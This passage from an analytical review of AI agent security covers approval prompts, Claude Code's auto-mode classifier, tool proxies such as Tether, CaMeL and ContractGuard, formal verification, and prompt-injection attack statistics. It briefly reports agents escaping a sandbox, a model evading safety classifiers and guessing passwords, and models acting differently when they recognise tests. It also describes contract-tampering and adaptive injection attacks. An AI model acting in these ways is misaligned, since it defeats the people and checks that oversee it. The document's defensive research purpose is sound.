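More information clearly helped. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between the last two rows runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either display. Participants also had more reason than usual to be suspicious, because half of the actions were harmful. Real users rarely encounter an attack, and few would spend half a minute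 on each of a hundred requests.

Another approach is to let each approval cover more actions, but only within a specific boundary. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" works this way instead of applying to every use of the tool, so someone who clicks it without reading permits less. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred this system to ordinary requests. However, a boundary can still include a harmful action.

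Anthropic has instead replaced most requests for approval with a classifier, a model that reviews each tool call and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. This "auto mode" became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In the study with testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they rejected. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

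Auto mode also did better in ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

These results make a good case for replacing a tired reviewer with a classifier, but the classifier can still miss attacks. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode, and the classifier missed 7 percent of the attacks even after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Human review may work better there than the 13.6 percent figure suggests if such requests are rare, since users do reject many plans.

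### Limits of principle and gaps in engineering

Some of these harms would remain no matter how well engineers built the proxy. If an attacker controls all the evidence about a bill, no check can distinguish a false bill from a true one. A proxy can't control what people do after reading a misleading answer. It also can't hide every refusal, because an agent needs to know whether its action took place. And if a user asks an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, the stranger gains some of the user's authority. A policy can narrow that authority, but removing it entirely would mean refusing the task.

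Other failures come from choices that developers could change. Developers can treat anything without a label as untrusted, although they can't tell where a pasted sentence came from by its words alone. They can extend checks to fields that ConfGuard ignores, and show users the effect of a command instead of its text. They can also make sure the action a person approves is the one that runs. Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that the two can differ, and their own system ties each approval to the exact arguments the person reviewed.

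## Keeping the proxy small enough to audit

Developers can close many of these gaps by giving the proxy more labels, more fields to check, or a display that explains what a command will do. But each addition is more code that has to work. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely, and a proxy that grows with every repair may eventually fail that requirement.

### What the guarantee rests on

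A proxy's trusted computing base includes every component that its guarantee depends on, whether or not the component deserves trust. A component belongs to the base if a forbidden action could occur when that component is faulty or under an attacker's control. The agent's model doesn't belong, because the proxy should stop forbidden actions whatever the model outputs.

The gateway in the earlier company example allows payments only to listed suppliers and only up to 500 dollars. Each decision takes two comparisons, which a programmer could check in a minute, but the guarantee depends on much more than those comparisons.

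| Component | An error that would defeat the payment rule |
|---|---|
| Parser | It reads a different amount from the one the payment tool reads |
| Policy engine | It applies the rules in the wrong order |
| Policy text | Someone typed 5,000 instead of 500 |
| Label assignment | It marks an outsider's bank details as the owner's |
| Tool descriptions | A tool that sends money claims only to draft a payment |
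| Credential store | It gives the agent the bank password, so the agent no longer needs the gateway |
| Isolation layer | It leaves the agent another route to the bank |
| Any model that writes policy | It adds a supplier whom nobody approved |

The isolation layer is often the largest of these. If the agent runs in a container, the layer includes the whole Linux kernel. It also includes any service inside the boundary with its own connection to the outside, like the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

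A model that writes policy is the hardest part to audit, because nobody can establish what it will do by reading it. Designers can sometimes remove it from the base by checking its output. Progent's solver, for example, accepts a policy change automatically only if the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused. A bad change that passes this check may make the agent less useful, but it can't make it more dangerous. The solver replaces the model in the base, which is an improvement. However, the solver has nothing to compare the first policy with, so the model that wrote it stays in the base unless a person reviews that policy.

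### Precision adds code

Crude rules need little code. A proxy could refuse all uploads once the agent has opened a sensitive file, and it would only need to store whether the agent has opened one. But it would also refuse many harmless uploads. To refuse fewer, it has to track which files contain the sensitive data, and the tracking code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

*Tether*, a November 2026 paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, gives an example of how quickly this grows. A coding agent may read a sensitive list of its company's servers and may upload status reports to GitHub, but it must not upload the list. The agent uploads a report. Later it copies the server list into the report file and requests the same upload again. The proxy should allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the two requests are identical.

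For comparison, the researchers also wrote policies for this example in Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules with memory. If the agent has typed file tools (separate tools for operations such as copying and writing), the record of each copy names its source and destination, so a rule can block the upload of any file that the server list was copied to. If the agent has a general shell instead, each record contains only the text of a command. Dogwood's conditions on past events can match that text exactly but can't extract file names from it, so the rule misses any other command with the same effect.

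Even with typed tools, the rule fails if the data passes through an intermediate file. Dogwood keeps a log of events but no label on each file, so someone has to write a separate pattern for every route. With *m* kinds of copying operation and routes of up to *k* steps, the number of patterns is

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ.

With three operations, blocking every route of up to four steps takes 120 patterns, and a five-step route would still get through. A single broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list. That would cover every route, but it would also block an unrelated report.

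The Tether system keeps a label on each file and copies the label whenever data moves, so one rule applies no matter how many steps the data goes through. This makes the policy much shorter, but the system has to work out which files each command read and wrote. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the real file system and records its system calls, while a local proxy holds any network requests. From these records it infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". It releases a request only if the policy allows every action so far, and keeps file changes only if the policy allows the whole command.

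Typed tools avoid most of this machinery because the proxy can determine a call's effect from its name and arguments. They suit an assistant with a few fixed jobs. But a coding agent needs to run compilers, tests and its own scripts, so its designer must either trust the tracing code or accept cruder rules.

### What Tether proves and assumes

The researchers wrote Tether's policy engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their prototype runs the same monitor definition that the proofs cover, so the two can't diverge.

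Four theorems hold for every policy in the language. Adding a rule never overrides another rule's refusal. A policy that requires another can't permit what the other refuses. The order of the rules makes no difference. A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges as they were.

The researchers also proved seven properties of the particular policy they used in their tests. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, data labelled secret never enters its context. Such a theorem has the form

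for every sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ of allowed actions, the state after *a*ₙ is not a bad state.

The proof works by induction. The property holds at the start, and every kind of allowed action preserves it, so it holds after any number of actions. A language model helped write the proofs, but it isn't part of the trusted computing base, because Lean rejects a proof that contains a mistake.

These theorems are about abstract actions, and none of them shows that Tether correctly infers those actions from a real command. If Tether overlooks a copy, the label doesn't move with the data, and the verified engine allows an upload it should have refused. According to *Tether*, the guarantee therefore depends on the operating system's kernel, the code that traces system calls, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the inference code, and Lean's own checker, compiler and runtime. The paper treats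 attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox as out of scope.

The researchers relied on testing to check the inference code. They generated random chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the results. They also set an adversarial agent against the whole system. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as they closed gaps in the tracing. This shows that the gaps they found were real and fixable, but it doesn't show how many remain.

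On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier discussed earlier, blocked 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave the classifier Tether's policy, those rates fell to 89.2 percent and 3.5 percent.

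The perfect score needs some discounting because the researchers refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks and counted only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Tether can't yet interpret databases or background processes, although it can block them outright. It also can't recognise a malicious change to code that the agent has permission to edit.

Some of the false alarms come from the limits of tracing. In 17 of the 74 cases, the agent had opened a sensitive file, typically while searching through many files. System calls show that a program opened a file but not whether it used the contents, so Tether treats every opened file as used.

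### CaMeL's restricted Python

CaMeL's base includes the interpreter that runs the planning model's programs, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object to the language of those programs. Restricted Python is familiar to developers, but Tallam and Miller argue that it inherits three features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs:

- Dynamic typing lets a variable hold a number at one moment and a piece of text at another, so an analyser can't always tell what kind of value will reach a tool.
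- An exception, which Python raises when something goes wrong, can send the program to a distant line. If the error occurs only when a secret has a certain value, it also gives away something about the secret.
- Reflection lets a program inspect or change its own structure while running, so its text doesn't fully determine what it will do.

Tallam and Miller would replace Python with a small language designed for security, with fixed limits on loops, simple conditions, and no functions that take other functions as inputs. Each value's label would be part of its type, so a compiler could reject a plan that puts an untrusted address into a payment, just as it rejects an attempt to multiply a number by a word. They would also build a formal model of the interpreter and policy engine and prove non-interference, meaning that secrets could affect public outputs only through approved exceptions.

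They proposed this language but did not build it. LLMbda's verified form of non-interference has since supplied part of what they wanted, although LLMbda checks labels at run time instead of building them into types.

Some of Tallam and Miller's other suggestions would enlarge the system. For example, they would save time by storing plans known to be safe and reusing them for similar requests. That is sensible engineering, but the store has to return the right plan, so it must be audited too.

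### What CaMeLoT proves and assumes

CaMeLoT, the September 2026 extension that checks CaMeL's plans before they run, suggests that Python is workable but that the analyser needs extra code to cope with it. CaMeL already excludes some of Python's awkward features, such as unrestricted loops, and Nikolaou and colleagues could break its plans down into four kinds of step: tool calls, assignments, branches and loops. They still had to convert each tool call to a standard form, because Python allows several ways of writing the same call. When a plan used an operation that CaMeLoT didn't support, such as changing a list in place, the planning model had to rewrite the plan.

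Once CaMeLoT has translated a plan into a set of states, a model checker called nuXmv tests rules such as

**AG**(send message ⇒ recipient trusted),

where **AG** means "at every point on every path". If the check succeeds, no branch of the modelled plan sends a message to an untrusted recipient.

This result applies to the model of the plan. It assumes that the translation from Python is faithful, that the sources have the right labels and that nuXmv works correctly. The translation leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, which at worst makes CaMeLoT reject a safe plan. It also leaves out the actual values and the lists of permitted readers, which could make CaMeLoT accept an unsafe plan, so CaMeL has to check those values and lists when the plan runs.

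CaMeLoT also treats each tool as a black box. For instance, it can prove that a plan always reaches the step that closes an incident ticket, but not that the step will succeed, because the ticketing system might be down.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in full. They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In 22 cases, both systems permitted a plan that didn't do what the user had asked. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75. CaMeL alone blocked nine plans, mostly because of facts available only at run time, and CaMeLoT alone blocked seven. CaMeLoT can therefore reject some bad plans early, but it can't replace CaMeL's checks.

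The same paper tested a way to rely less on a model for writing rules. CaMeLoT can derive extra rules from the user's request, such as "request approval before isolating a computer". The model chooses from ten fixed forms and fills in the tool names. Ordinary code then rejects unknown names and produces the logical formula. This gave valid formulas for all 97 tasks. When four models wrote formulas directly, the number of tasks with no invalid formulas ranged from 12 for the weakest model to 96 for the best.

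A valid formula can still express the wrong rule. The derived rules required exactly the right set of consequential actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. The fixed forms prevent syntax errors, which better models rarely make, but someone still has to check whether each rule matches the request.

### Trust in tool descriptions

A gate that decides by reading tool descriptions depends on those descriptions being true. Iyer and Babu (2026) studied this in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, using a gate they had designed earlier, which hides a dangerous tool unless the task requires it and the user has authorised it. The gate reads a "contract" for each tool, which states what the tool needs and produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. An attacker who can change a contract can make the gate offer the agent a dangerous tool, without having to persuade the agent of anything.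 The risk is realistic because agents often get their tool descriptions from third-party servers, for example through the Model Context Protocol.

Protecting the statements of what a tool needs and produces matters more than protecting its risk rating. The gate first finds the most efficient series of tools that completes the task, and checks risk only afterwards. If the user wants a summary of an email, a tool that sends email isn't part of that series, so falsely rating it "low risk" normally has no effect. Falsely claiming that it produces the summary would make it part of the series. In tests on eight high-risk tools, falsifying both what a tool needed and what it produced exposed all of them, while falsifying only the risk rating exposed a quarter.

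ContractGuard, their defence, adds three checks. It verifies who signed each contract, compares the important fields with a trusted signed copy, and ignores any effect a tool has at run time but did not declare.

Iyer and Babu tested ContractGuard on a simulated set of 100 tools, with an agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could. They defined 256 combinations of changes that an attacker might make and searched them for each of the eight high-risk tools. Some combination succeeded against seven of the tools when there were no checks, only the first, or only the first two. The agent could legitimately obtain authorisation to use the eighth. With all three checks, no combination succeeded. ContractGuard did not affect tasks with honest contracts.

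During development, the search found a combination that got past an earlier version of the second check, which covered only some of the fields, so Iyer and Babu extended the check to the rest. A repeat with six commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same zeros, but this adds little because no model in this set-up can call a tool that the gate has hidden.

The result covers only the changes that Iyer and Babu modelled, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the trusted copy. If someone has, ContractGuard will restore the false contracts. The third check happens after the tool has run, so it can't recall an email or a payment. Protecting one signed list is still easier than protecting every description from every server. But a signature shows only that a description hasn't changed since someone signed it, so a person must make sure that it was accurate when signed.

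### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code does what a precise specification says. Until recently, the work it required was a strong reason to keep the trusted part of a system tiny. The standard example is seL4, a very small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports a lower but still considerable ratio of proof to code for CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

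In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a joint project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-standing bugs in the process. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines.

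No person could review the model's millions of lines of proof, but nobody needs to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense. The trusted computing base therefore includes the checker but not the model or its proofs.

The properties were much narrower than those proved for seL4, so the costs aren't directly comparable. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that certain test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A similar proof for a gateway's parser would be valuable, since the parser handles whatever a hostile agent sends it. But a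 parser can misread 740 dollars as 74 without crashing, and ruling that out would require a specification of what each call means.

### Whether the policy is right

The standing objection to all this work is that a proof shows only that code meets its specification. If the policy is wrong, a verified proxy will still enforce it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, on the blog of a company that sells verification. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Keles, who is optimistic about verification, also warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems described this way can still have bugs.

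In Tether's published policy, a file that matches no labelling rule counts as public and trusted by default. If someone forgets to label a file of passwords, the agent can read it. This doesn't violate the theorem that secret data never enters the agent's context, because the policy doesn't count the passwords as secret. Another theorem says that the agent can contact only local machines, the application's own services and hosts declared for the task. The default list of declared hosts is a wildcard that matches every host, so the agent can contact any host until someone replaces the wildcard. The researchers configured labels and lists for each task in their tests, and anyone who reuses the policy would have to do the same.

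The usual reply is that people can read and test a policy much more easily than the code that enforces it. Anyone at the company can read the two conditions on payments and try them on last month's invoices. Proof also helps with longer policies, because the properties to prove can be simpler than the rules. A manager who couldn't follow the 24 rules in Tether's test policy could still judge whether "secret data never leaves the local network" is the right aim. If the rules don't achieve that aim, a search may find a sequence of actions that violates it, which shows the policy's author what to fix.

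This is a good reply as long as the policy stays short, but useful policies tend to grow. *Tether* notes that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took around five years to develop. Tallam and Miller expect CaMeL to have a similar problem in large organisations, because each tool has its own policy function in Python. With hundreds of tools, the functions would accumulate duplicate and inconsistent rules, and nobody could audit them in one place. They recommend a policy language such as Rego, in which an author can write a common rule like "share only within the company" once and use it for many tools. A reviewer then reads the rule only once, but must still check that every tool that shares data uses it.

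## Estimating the risk that remains

An agent may still lose a company money even if the company has audited its gateway, proved parts of it correct and kept its payment policy short. The size of the loss depends on the harm the policy permits, the chance that enforcement fails, and the chance that the agent attempts something harmful. An attempt here means any request that would do harm if it went through, whatever its cause. Published attack success rates often mix these quantities, although the evidence for each is different.

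### A cap that doesn't depend on the model

Suppose the company's gateway allows three payments a day of at most 500 dollars each. If the gateway enforces these limits, the company can lose at most 3 × 500 = 1,500 dollars a day through the payment tool, however often an attacker hijacks the agent. This maximum doesn't depend on any estimate about the model, so it stays the same when the company changes models or attackers find a better injection.

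If enforcement fails, the agent might empty the account. Let *a* be the chance that the agent attempts a harmful payment on a given day, *q* the chance that enforcement fails on such a day, and *B* the account balance in dollars. The expected loss for the day is then at most

*a* × (1,500 + *q* × *B*).

With a balance of $200,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, this comes to $1,700 even if the agent attempts a harmful payment every day.

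*q* depends on the agent as well as the gateway. A model that misreads an invoice will rarely find a flaw in the gateway by accident, but a capable model may look for one, as OpenAI's agents did before they escaped from their sandbox. An estimate of *q* from tests with a weak agent could therefore be far too low for a strong one.

The cap also covers only one tool and one day. If forged invoices go unnoticed for 30 days, the loss could reach 45,000 dollars, so the total depends on how quickly someone checks the accounts. Some harms have no useful cap. A limit of three emails a day does little to protect a customer list, because a single email can contain the whole list.

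### Attempts without an attacker

The chance that a model attempts harm on its own initiative isn't zero. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught some attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions. In one case, an early version of the model guessed passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

It is hard to turn such cases into a probability, partly because models can recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge found evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this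 changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A low rate of bad behaviour in an audit may therefore not carry over to real work.

### Repeated attempts

Developers publish much more about attempts that an attacker provokes. The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were attack success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63.0 percent for a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports them. They come from a benchmark of tool use called Agent Red Teaming (ART), although Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to tests in coding environments. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the security company Gray Swan collected the attacks from a public arena for expert testers, then selected those that worked against several models. In the separate coding tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking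 succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 10.0 percent with 200.

If each attempt on ART had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)*ᵏ*,

which is about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent.

One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If nine out of ten tasks resist every attack and attacks on the tenth succeed half the time, the average success rate for one attempt is 5 percent. After ten attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at the tenth and still failed at the other nine, so the average is about 10 percent, not the 40 percent expected if every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success. Because the average describes none of the ten tasks,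 a company would need to know which kind of task its agent does.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has more recent figures. Anthropic had retired ART because Claude models were at or near the best possible score. On its replacement, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, an attacker had a 0.2 percent chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0 percent with fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. These results show clear progress, but the attacks and scenarios differ from ART's, so dividing one set of figures by the other would not measure the improvement.

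In the same system card, the measured risk depends heavily on whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. In a coding test, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected number of scenarios with at least one success would be about 27. In a similar test on tasks that used a computer's screen, 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 15, were in one of the 14 scenarios, so the success rate was about 7.5 percent in that scenario and zero in the rest.

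A low rate can also come from a test in which the attacker made many attempts. Anthropic reported that 1.4 percent of all the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered in a web browser with improved safeguards succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds could be much higher than 1.4 percent.

Results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. When Claude Mythos 5 had no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts in the coding test but 29.7 percent in a browser test. Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. On the benchmark that replaced ART, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most robust of three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, published in August, Luna did best at 2.94 percent and Sol worst at 3.77 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6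 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

### Static and adaptive evaluation

A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks, which researchers often wrote before the defence existed. An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker revise the attacks in response to the defence. In 2025, adaptive testing overturned the results of the twelve model-level defences mentioned earlier.

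Some tests fall between the two. In the coding test of Opus 5, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against older models. In the computer-use test, it practised directly on the test cases. Anthropic considers this generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That argument is reasonable for a company's private agent, but it applies less to a product that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own copy.

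Results from adaptive attacks also go out of date as attackers improve. In the July 2026 coding test, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3 percent for a single attempt against the older Opus 4.5 in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the test had become harder.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Almost all the published results for proxies come from static benchmarks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported an independent adaptive test of Progent, the tool gateway whose policy a language model writes for each task. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The test covered eight user tasks and every planted attack in each of three AgentDojo settings, and they ran it three times.

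The standard attack was AgentDojo's usual planted message. The adaptive version added wording meant to make the policy-writing model treat the attacker's action as a legitimate part of the task. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
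| Office workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent clearly helped, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. But that result could reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey the planted instruction at all. That would explain the fall on Slack, and Progent's guarantees would have had little to do with it.

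The office workspace provides no evidence about Progent's effectiveness, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues confirmed that the planted text reached the small model, but the model ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding the workspace, the averages would be 38.7 percent with no defence, 6.4 percent with Progent and 4.0 percent under the adaptive attack.

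Progent also made the agent less useful. The share of tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. Banking was unaffected, but in the other two settings the agent completed about half as many tasks or fewer. Each task also needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

The test covered one defence, one small model and one type of adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent security tools built on the same general approach, though they call the result preliminary and say it doesn't prove that proxies resist adaptive attackers. They did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, or attacks that use only actions the policy permits. The second omission matters more for the company with the payment agent, because its cap is meant to limit harm from permitted actions.

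Narisetty and colleagues recommend that future tests use an attacker who knows the policy and can target the labels and the people who approve exceptions, and exploit any information that refusals reveal. They also recommend reporting how often the system asks for approval, along with attack success, utility and delay, because a defence could otherwise score well by passing every difficult decision to the user.

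### When an agent is safe because it does nothing

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on tasks that are harder to plan in advance. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, the programming site GitHub and daily life, and combining them with planted attacks gives 560 cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan as it learns more and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before checkout. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

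The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o, as percentages. DRIFT is a system that plans first but can approve some departures from the plan. PIGuard is a classifier that looks for injections in what the agent reads.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
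| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but this is uninformative because the agent also completed no tasks. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, which doesn't work for any of the tasks in AgentDyn. Progent can update its policy during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

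Dividing successful attacks by completed tasks roughly allows for this. Under attack, the ratio was about 68 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks with no defence, 29 with Progent and 3 with DRIFT. Progent improved the ratio, but much of its low attack rate came from stopping work of every kind. DRIFT's result is more encouraging, although it still halved the number of tasks completed.

These results probably understate what the defences could do with a person available. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking, but systems such as CaMeL rely on the user to approve exceptions. The attacks were also static and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, weak against the newest models. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about lost usefulness than about security.

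### Security relative to a reference agent

Unlike a benchmark, a proof can cover every attack of a stated kind. But the proof needs a definition of security that a useful agent could satisfy. Non-interference, for example, is too strict for an assistant that replies to meeting requests, because the assistant has to tell outsiders when its owner is free.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor and start with the same private data, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Consider two versions of the owner's secrets. An agent leaks the difference between them if an attacker who sends it the same messages in both cases observes different results. If *L*(agent) is the set of all pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart in this way, relative security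 requires

*L*(real agent) ⊆ *L*(reference agent).

In the paper's example, a planted instruction makes the assistant send its owner's calendar to an attacker. This doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by sending a genuine meeting request. If the instruction makes the assistant include a password reset code, the assistant does violate relative security, because no message would make the reference agent send that code. The definition thus separates what an injection adds from what the task already gives away, and what the task gives away belongs with the harm that the policy permits.

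The paper's main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that removes every tool an injection could call. If the monitor applies the fence when the agent first reads untrusted text and never restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure under any plan. If the agent instead reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool for sending messages, an injection in the email has time to send the secret. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker observes the messages but not their timing. The model may obey planted text at any moment, but on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem does not cover a model that adjusts its behaviour in response to the monitor's refusals, which is a significant gap for very capable models.

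To use this method, an analyst has to supply:

- a fixed plan and an exact description of the monitor
- a list of the secrets and trusted inputs
- a statement of what the attacker can observe
- a statement of what an injection can make the model do.

The real system must also match the model in the proof. It needs complete mediation, which here includes every untrusted read, and attackers must not be able to write to any trusted source. Treating a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations as trusted would break the second condition. Agents whose model chooses each action as it goes have no fixed plan, so they have no reference agent to be compared with.

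Relative security can also permit larger leaks than it seems to. For example, a task might let an outsider guess a secret number and learn whether the guess is right. For any two numbers, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. An injection that reveals the whole number therefore passes the test, although a single guess would have revealed only one bit. The paper discusses a stricter, uniform version of the definition for such cases.

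A monitor that refuses every call also passes, because neither agent then discloses anything. This is the same problem as CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn. The paper likewise advises checking separately that the agent can finish its tasks. The definition also leaves out injections that cause damage without leaking anything, such as an unwanted payment.

### Probability bounds for uncertain conditions

Some policies depend on facts that software can only estimate, such as whether a file contains personal information. A monitor that treats any probability below 50 percent as "no" discards information about risk. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45 percent chance of containing a secret and another a 25 percent chance. The monitor will allow an action that uses both, even though the chance that at least one contains a secret is about 59 percent if the two judgments are independent, and could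 be as high as 70 percent if they aren't.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate a worst case instead. In their example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and prepares to send it to an outside company. File A has a 90 percent chance of being sensitive and file B a 20 percent chance. The tool fails 10 percent of the time. The outgoing file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

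If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the redaction tool might fail only on sensitive files, in which case A contributes 10 percent instead of 9. The leak from A might also happen only when B is harmless, so that the two risks never overlap. The worst case is then

0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

A company that blocks any action with at least a 30 percent chance of a leak would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second.

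Finding the exact worst case requires searching every possible pattern of dependence, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of individual facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its estimate is never below the true worst case. Using it may block some safe actions, but if the inputs are right, no action will be allowed because its risk was underestimated.

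Those inputs include a rule for how each tool passes sensitive data along, a range for every uncertain probability, any known dependence between failures, and the threshold at which the monitor should block an action. Engineers can estimate a tool's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers. If it never fails in *N* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is

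1 − 0.05^(1/*N*),

or about 1 percent for 300 trials. A tool with a perfect record in 300 trials should therefore enter the calculation with a failure rate of 1 percent, not zero.

The method also assumes that attackers can't change how often a tool fails. This may be true if the tool receives only trusted data or resists deliberate manipulation, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues don't test this. If an attacker could write text that the redaction tool always missed, its failure rate on ordinary files would be irrelevant. In the example, the worst case would rise from 30 to 100 percent.

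### When layers fail together

A second layer helps less if it tends to fail when the first one does. If two layers fail with probabilities *p* and *r*, the chance that both fail is *p* × *r* when their failures are independent, but it can be as high as the smaller of *p* and *r* when they are not. For example, if each layer misses 1 percent of attacks, both will miss 1 in 10,000 attacks if their failures are independent, and up to 1 in 100 otherwise.

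Multiplying the failure rates of two layers understates the risk when the layers tend to fail together. The clearest case is running the same redaction tool twice. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that a tool that misses a piece of personal information the first time will miss it again. If the tool fails 10 percent of the time, the risk after two runs is therefore still 10 percent, not the 1 percent that multiplying would give. The same objection applies to two containers that share a kernel, two classifiers with the same blind spot, or any two layers when an attacker can keep revising a single message until it gets past both.

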